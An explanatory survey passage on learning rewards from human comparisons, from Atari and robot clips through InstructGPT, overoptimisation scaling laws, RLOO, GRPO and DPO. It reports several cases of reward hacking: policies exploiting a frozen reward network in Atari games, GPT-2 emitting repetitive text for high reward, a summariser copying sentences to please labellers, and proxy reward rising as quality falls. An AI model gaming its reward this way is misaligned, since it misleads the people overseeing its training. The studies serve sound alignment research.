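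Comparing single moments instead of clips also worked much worse for the same number of answers, though Christiano and colleagues tried this only on the robots. The system learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less from each frame, so the best length depended on how long a person needed to judge a clip. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

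The choice of questions mattered less than one might expect. On some tasks, picking the pairs on which the networks disagreed was worse than picking at random. Later results are mixed:

- Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no improvement over random choice and dropped the extra networks, which had slowed down training.
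- *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement beat random choice in every setting tried on a running task. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial answers, probably too few to train networks whose disagreement means anything, and with 100, which were enough for a good reward without careful selection.
- *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement because it had reliably produced the best policies in a comparison by Lee and colleagues.
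- *LEMUR* (2026), on learning from several judges with conflicting preferences, measured a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs. How much behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more.

Careful selection probably helps when answers are scarce but not extremely scarce, and the length of the clips deserves attention first.

In the remaining test, the network received the true total reward of each clip, instead of comparisons between clips, and learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, although a score contains far more information. Christiano and colleagues think the rewards varied too much in size for the network to predict them well, whereas with comparisons it only has to predict which clip has the higher total. In the games, they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed this problem,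 and neither method was consistently better.

These scores came from a program, so the test doesn't show how well people would do at scoring. Christiano and colleagues report that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they give no measurements. When Kreutzer and colleagues measured consistency for translations a year later, the difference was small.

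### What was new

Christiano and colleagues say that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They took the idea of choosing questions by uncertainty from Daniel and colleagues, and used standard policy optimisers with nearly standard settings. Wirth and colleagues had already asked new questions after each policy update in their 2016 method.

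The main novelty was the scale of the problems. Akrour and colleagues had worked on problems with at most four degrees of freedom or small sets of states, and their utility function was linear in hand-coded features. The 2017 system controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and played games from screen images, without hand-coded features.

The 2017 system needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had used, but less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison must therefore have taken less than a tenth as long, which was the purpose of using short clips. Wirth and colleagues similarly judged in their survey that the method scaled much better and allowed more expressive utilities, but needed a lot of preferences.

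People also played a larger part than in most earlier work on comparisons, where programs gave the answers. Unlike the live trainers in work by Pilarski, MacGlashan and their colleagues, they didn't have to watch the policy the whole time it was learning.

Matthew Rahtz later reproduced parts of the OpenAI and DeepMind system independently. His version learned to play Pong using answers from a program, and to stay alongside other cars in Enduro using answers from people.

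### Adding demonstrations

A policy can't use comparisons to learn about places it never reaches. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of precise moves before anything good happens, so almost every pair of early clips is a tie. Comparisons are also slow. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can convey a few hundred bits of information per hour this way.

They therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert playing. They then used comparisons of the policy's own clips to train a reward network, as in 2017, and the policy learned from that reward while new comparisons kept arriving. In some runs, the system also generated comparisons automatically by pairing the policy's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

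They tested this on nine games, with up to 6,800 answers per game, mostly from a program. At 750 answers an hour, that many would take a person about nine hours. Combining comparisons with imitation beat imitation alone on every game except Private Eye, where comparisons made the results much worse unless the system added the answers generated from demonstrations. On Pong and Enduro, the system played better than people do.

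The demonstrations helped greatly in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q*bert, demonstrations with about 1,100 answers worked better than 6,800 answers without them. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge contained only about 20 minutes of play, so they took little human time to add. In Enduro, the demonstrations did harm because the expert wasn't very good at the game.

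Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the policy gradient with DQN, an off-policy method that learns the value of each action from stored experience. Their program rescored old steps with the current reward network each time it used them, much as PEBBLE later did for robots. Without demonstrations, and with a program answering, the approximate game scores were:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 answers | 2017 policy gradient, 5,500 answers |
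|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither optimiser is better overall. Because the systems also differed in other ways, the table can't show which optimiser works better with a changing reward. It does show that the 2017 procedure didn't depend on a policy gradient.

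### When people try to help, and when the reward stops changing

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors judge clips, and in most games the results were similar to those from the program's judgments. The contractors' judgments led to better results only in BeamRider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of this was carelessness. People gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from people trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked down clips in which the player died, although dying costs no points, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The same habit of rewarding progress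 had helped in Enduro in 2017. It seems to help only when the policy has to make progress to collect the reward.

To measure how far a policy would exploit its reward, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy was not significantly better in any game than those trained while the reward was still changing, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the network overvalued and repeated it.

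The original policies could have found the same loopholes. But when a policy starts to exploit one during ordinary training, clips of that behavior soon appear among the questions, the judge marks them down, and training on those answers corrects the reward network. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance from such exploitation, especially when the answers contained errors, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward network was frozen.

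A program with access to the true score judged most of these runs, giving answers after every 100,000 steps. Human contractors answered about every six hours, or once every 1.2 million steps, so a policy had more time to go wrong between answers. New answers also help only if the judge can see what is wrong, and the person watching the robot hand in 2017 could not see its mistake.

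## Applying the procedure to language models

From 2019, researchers at OpenAI used comparisons to train language models, neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Much of the 2017 procedure carried over, but a policy that writes text needs no simulator and has already learned a great deal before this training begins. These two differences eventually let researchers simplify the policy gradient almost back to REINFORCE.

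### A whole answer as one action

The policy receives a prompt x, such as a question, and writes an answer y. If each token is an action and the text so far is the state, as in the translation work of Nguyen and colleagues, the probability of the answer is a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The environment only adds each new token to the text, so we can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls this a "bandit environment". It presents a prompt, takes one answer, gives one reward and ends the episode.

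A language model can answer the same prompt any number of times, so comparisons are fairer because both answers start from the same place. With robots, this required a simulator that could be reset to the same state.

Scoring the whole answer at once also eases credit assignment. The 2017 reward network had to divide each judgement among the steps of a clip, while a reward model for text gives the finished answer a single score, which can be lower if the last sentence contradicts the rest. This signal is coarser, however, because the update multiplies the gradient for every token in the answer by the same number. Rewarding a good answer with one wrong date therefore also reinforces the date. Only training on other answers, with and without the error, can correct this.

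Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, makes exploration easier. An untrained policy would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so people would have little basis for preferring one answer to another. A pretrained model mostly writes readable sentences, so the first comparisons can be about tone or accuracy. But a policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy writes. If the pretrained model gives a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, that kind will probably never come up in a run of two million answers.

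The one-step view also leaves out conversation. If the user's next message depends on the answer, the environment matters again, and a judgement of one answer may miss its effect on later turns.

### Charging the policy for moving away

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-2, OpenAI's 774-million-parameter language model. In one test they rewarded cheerful text, using a program trained to recognise positive product reviews. With no other constraint, the policy continued a romantic passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Such text earned a high reward, although no person would have preferred it.

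Their remedy, which they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, was the KL penalty. The policy π is trained on a modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2.0, β is 0.1 and the log-probability ratio is 5, so the policy is now about 148 times as likely to give this answer as the starting model was. The penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. If the policy had become 148 times less likely to give the answer, the penalty would turn into a bonus and the total would be 2.5. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models.

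The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a few answers, as an entropy bonus does, and keeps it near the kind of text that people compared to train the reward model. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent, because people judged only its style.

TRPO and PPO also limit change, but they measure it from a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can add up to a large drift. The KL penalty measures it from a fixed starting point. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

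π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

which has the same form as the solution in relative entropy policy search. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the other. Even a small β therefore leaves room for large changes, though it never makes an answer possible that the starting model would not give.

A programming error showed how well the penalty preserves fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty term, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. Since the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon produced only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered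 the error only after it had finished.

### The summariser that learned to copy

For the main experiments, people read a passage and chose the best of four continuations or summaries. Using four options spread the effort of reading the passage over more candidates. The researchers had also tried asking for a score from 1 to 10, but good labellers differed in how they used the scale, and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

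The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produced a single number. For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. People preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive text and 86% of the time when the aim was vivid description. Neither using 20,000 choices nor collecting new ones during training clearly improved the results.

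For summarisation, the policy was trained on 60,000 human choices. People preferred its summaries to those written by humans for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the policy had learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

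Copying had an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles, and 26 and 29 were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying. Looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy, so the policy may have learned to suit labellers who used that shortcut.

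The researchers blamed the quality of the data, and partly the way they had collected it. As in 2017, labelling, reward fitting and policy training ran at the same time. An error in any one of them could break the whole run, and by the time the team detected a careless labeller, the reward model had often already been trained on that person's answers. Collecting all the comparisons at the start also hurt performance. On Reddit, people preferred the summariser trained with fresh comparisons 64% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, or 71% according to its introduction. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a batch of comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy with that model frozen, and repeating.

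### Batches, better labels and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out this plan on Reddit posts. They sent labellers large batches of pairs of summaries and retrained on all the answers collected so far. They eventually released 64,832 comparisons. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

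The policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate human summaries. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to those of the Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. The policies also wrote good summaries of news articles, though they had not been trained on any.

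These results took thousands of hours of labelling, so the team couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiment shows that comparisons helped a great deal, but not how much of the gain the team could have achieved by spending the same money on better demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues then moved from one task to almost any request. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and worked mainly with prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Training had three stages:

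1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's score and a KL penalty charged at every token.

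Ranking several answers together takes much less reading than judging each pair separately. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,000 rankings imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used the smaller reward model partly because one with 175 billion parameters sometimes trained unstably.

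The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, though that comparison includes the benefit of the demonstrations as well as the rankings. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the policy hadn't merely learned the habits of particular labellers.

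Training also made the models worse on some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Mixing in updates that improve the prediction of ordinary text reversed much of this decline, and contractors liked the answers no less.

The table shows how the parts of the 2017 system changed.

| | Robots and games, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
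|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained | Pretrained | Pretrained, then imitation | Pretrained, then imitation |
| The person's task | Choose between two clips | Choose the best of four texts | Choose between two summaries | Rank four to nine answers |
| When people judge | During training | During training, or all at the start | In large batches | Mostly before the policy gradient |
| Reward networks | Usually three, averaged | One | One | One |
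| Optimiser | TRPO or A2C | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| KL penalty from the starting policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers kept the logistic model of preferences throughout and extended it in 2019 to choices among four options. Because they used a single reward network, they could no longer choose questions by how much several networks disagreed, a method that had brought only mixed benefits. The most consequential change was the move away from continuous labelling. It improved the labels, but it meant training a policy for a long time on a frozen reward, and Ibarz and colleagues had seen Atari scores collapse under those conditions.

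### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested this danger with human judges. They trained several policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. A little training improved the summaries. Further training led to over-optimisation, in which people liked the summaries less while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, a higher predicted reward went with a worse summary.

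Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

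They used two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. This β is not the penalty coefficient. The PPO curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d is 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. At a divergence of 148 the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

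Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and going over the same data four times didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. It didn't over-optimise more than the smaller policy, and its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

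More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves without improving the direction in which it moves.

They suggest two causes. The first is noise, since choosing the highest proxy score partly selects answers whose score is too high by luck. With simple kinds of noise, this would only make the gain smaller than predicted. An actual decline probably comes from the second cause, that the policy produces text unlike anything in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

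The experiment included a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure described a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results from single questions are noisy, and this one also shows that the gold model is an imperfect judge.

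Fresh comparisons should help, as they did in 2017. If the designer divides the distance d into k stages and fits a new reward model for each, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of β d log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

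Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the designer allows. The reasoning treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, which limits the gain to roughly √(2 log 2M). Choosing the best of n answers costs a divergence of about log n, so an allowance of K is enough to choose among about e^K of them, which gives a limit of √(2K).

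If this is right, extra comparisons have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and each doubling of M justifies only about 0.7 more divergence, since log 2 is about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were noiseless and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Since Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, the recommended allowance may not transfer to PPO.

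### Replacing the value network with more answers

PPO normally uses a value network to estimate the advantage. For a language model, this is another large network, and in the summarisation work it was the same size as the policy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that it is also hard to train, because usually only the last token receives a reward. The network has to predict the score from a partial answer, though the score may depend on the rest.

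A simpler estimate is available because the policy can answer the same prompt repeatedly. The value of a prompt is just the average reward of the policy's answers to it, so a few extra answers can supply the baseline. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws k answers and compares each with the average of the others:

∇J ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [ Rᵢ − (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ ] ∇log π(yᵢ | x; θ)

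Here Rᵢ is the penalised reward of answer i. The estimate stays unbiased because the baseline excludes the answer's own reward and the other answers are drawn independently.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The rewards of the last three average 0.67, so the first answer's advantage is 2.0 − 0.67 = 1.33. The second answer's advantage is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the last two have advantages of −0.67 each. The policy becomes more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the last two, although all four rewards were positive.

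The method also suits rewards fitted to comparisons, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ between prompts. A baseline calculated separately for each prompt cancels the difference.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) tested these estimators on language models and argued that PPO is unnecessarily complicated for a pretrained policy. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and model tested, and RLOO also beat PPO on all of them. Treating the whole answer as one action performed as well as treating each token as an action, and learning was much faster. A plausible explanation is that PPO's protections were designed for policies trained from scratch, which one bad update can easily ruin. A pretrained policy already behaves sensibly,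 and the KL penalty helps keep it close to that behaviour.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also takes its baseline from a group of answers, but then divides by their spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO assigns the advantage Aᵢ to every token in answer i and uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, so it can reuse a batch for several updates. It normally adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

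For the four rewards above, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Before division by the standard deviation, they are ¾ of the RLOO advantages, so the two methods differ mainly in scale. The division removes the arbitrary scale of a fitted reward, but it also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 give the same advantages as 5, 2, 2 and 2, even if the reward model's error is much larger than 0.01. When all the answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

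Both methods save the memory a value network would use, but they require the policy to generate more answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that designers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than earlier methods used. Neither method identifies which part of an answer deserved the credit.

### Comparisons beside other sources of reward

An estimator such as GRPO needs a numerical score for each answer, but the score can come from any source. In DeepSeek's original version, a reward model scored the answers, according to the 2025 review of DeepSeek's techniques. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, presents GRPO as a method that needs no learned reward model. The two accounts differ because the need for a reward model depends on the task. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program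 can check the answer.

Two papers from May 2026 use a program to check answers. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. If one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, which trains a model to use software tools in mathematics, also takes its reward from a rule-based check and omits the KL penalty. Omitting the penalty makes sense if its main purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward is reliable, since a correct check works equally well on unfamiliar text.

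Checking answers with a program avoids the errors of a reward model, but few requests have an answer that a program can check. In the InstructGPT work, about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. For a story or a piece of advice, a person or a model still has to judge which version is better. The 2026 review therefore still describes fitting a reward model to preferences and training the policy on it as a stage after imitation. It attributes the benefit partly to exploration, because the policy can find answers better than those in the demonstrations and the reward model can score them higher.

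AI systems can also make the comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues used a vision-language model this way in their robot-arm experiments, and much of the research on over-optimisation also relies on AI judges. The 2024 study of methods without a reward model measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer, and Aouad and colleagues took all their labels from the 70-billion-parameter reward model. AI judges make it affordable to collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But a policy trained on those comparisons learns the judge's preferences along with any mistake the judge makes consistently, just as Ziegler and colleagues' summariser learned from its labellers to copy.

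## Which steps can be left out, and at what cost

The usual procedure for language models fits a reward model to comparisons, then trains the policy on fresh answers that the reward model scores. Both steps take a lot of compute. PPO may need four large networks at once (the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value network), and it has to generate text throughout training. Zeroth-order methods avoid the reward model by perturbing the policy's parameters, but they need a great many judgements. In 2023, several groups worked out another way to avoid a separate reward model, which is to fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons as if the policy were a reward model.

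### From the best policy back to the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the KL-penalised objective. For a prompt x, the policy should maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Four steps turn this into a loss that contains no reward model.

1. Solve for the best policy. Let π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy affects only the divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.
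2. Invert the formula to get the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
3. Substitute this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel.
4. Replace π* with the policy being trained, and fit it to the recorded comparisons.

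If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) ), where r̂(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and σ is the logistic function. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and it generates no text during training.

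The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, r̂ can represent any reward up to an added constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant affects neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy.

### An update without fresh answers

One step down the gradient of this loss changes the parameters by

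Δθ = α β w [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ], with w = σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) )

where α is the step size. The update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight w is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong answer winning, so the update is largest where the implied ranking is most wrong.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the log ratios of policy to starting model are +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The implied rewards are then 0.1 and −0.1, and the weight w is σ(−0.2), or about 0.45. With the ratios reversed, w would be about 0.55. The weight becomes small only after the policy has moved far from the starting model. At log ratios of +20 and −20, it is about 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the language model degenerate. That makes sense because a log-probability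 has no lower limit, so an unweighted update would keep lowering the rejected answer's probability.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE with two answers per prompt uses the same difference of gradients. Its update is half the reward difference times ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x). But REINFORCE draws both answers from the current policy, while DPO reuses the same recorded pairs. As the policy changes, DPO may keep adjusting answers that the policy no longer gives, and it gets no feedback on the new ones.

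### Early results against PPO

DPO leaves out the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, which didn't seem to hurt performance much in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. They first trained a model to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. At every KL divergence from the starting model, DPO earned a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's true scores.

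Rafailov and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best setting for output randomness. People comparing the two systems directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against the reference summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

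The third task, dialogue, gives less evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat even the pretrained model they had built their DPO policy from, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better, with much less computation per answer. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

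### The same idea for robots

For a robot, an action also affects which states come next, so its log-probability can't stand in for its immediate reward. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, instead recover the reward from the value of each action. For a given policy,

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states)

Hejna and Sadigh omit the reward network but keep the reinforcement learning. They calculate the reward from Q, the value of an action, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. If the action has a value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. They substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fit Q to the comparisons directly, while improving the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

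Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. This is harmful here because adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, or 100 when γ is 0.99, and the estimates can keep growing. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalising large implied rewards. Without the penalty, the score on one Hopper task fell from 74 to 10.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes that people judge a clip by the advantages of its actions rather than by its rewards. When the objective includes an entropy bonus, the best policy's log-probability for an action is proportional to its advantage. Adding up the log-probabilities along each of the two clips therefore gives the scores that the Bradley–Terry model needs, so the policy can learn without a value function. The assumption fails if people prefer a clip because it happened to start in a good position.

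An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, assume only that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. In each recorded state, they measure how far the policy's action is from the recorded action, and average over the clip. If d_w and d_l are the distances from the preferred and rejected clips, the policy maximises

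−log( 1 + exp(d_w − λ d_l) )

With λ = 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same score as distances of 5.2 and 5.8, so the policy could drift away from both clips. With λ = 0.5, the first pair scores −0.60 and the second −2.40, which discourages drifting. This distance doesn't penalise a good movement for coming a step late, as Wilson and colleagues' distance does. It also needs no simulator, because the policy only has to choose actions in recorded states.

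An and colleagues' method still trains a network to predict which clip a person would prefer. The network learns from 100 to 500 human comparisons, then labels pairs from a much larger set of recordings. On two tasks in which a 24-joint robotic hand handled a pen, the method's average score was 76, compared with 48 for the best baseline with a learned reward and 53 for the best with the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that value estimates work poorly with so many joints to control.

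On easier tasks, much depends on how well somebody has tuned the reward model. Both papers used the same human comparisons for four walking and hopping tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Recordings | An and colleagues | Hejna and Sadigh | Separate reward model, tuned by Hejna and Sadigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 73 | 74 | 70 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 107 | 75 | 103 |
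| Walker, medium quality | 51 | 60 | 69 |
| Walker, with expert data | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Training with a separate reward model gives the highest average score, about 88, against 85 for An and colleagues' method and 79 for Hejna and Sadigh's. The scores come from different code, so small differences mean little. An earlier implementation of the same kind of reward model scored only 12 on the first task. Part of the apparent advantage of leaving out the reward model can therefore come from comparing against a badly tuned one.

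The clearer advantages of inverse preference learning are that it used less than a tenth of the parameters of a leading reward-model method and that its scores varied less between runs. Its main weakness is that the implied reward and the policy change together, which sometimes makes training unstable.

### When PPO does better

Tuning matters for language models too. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 34-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Almost any alternative would have looked good compared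 with basic PPO, which may partly explain the early results for DPO.

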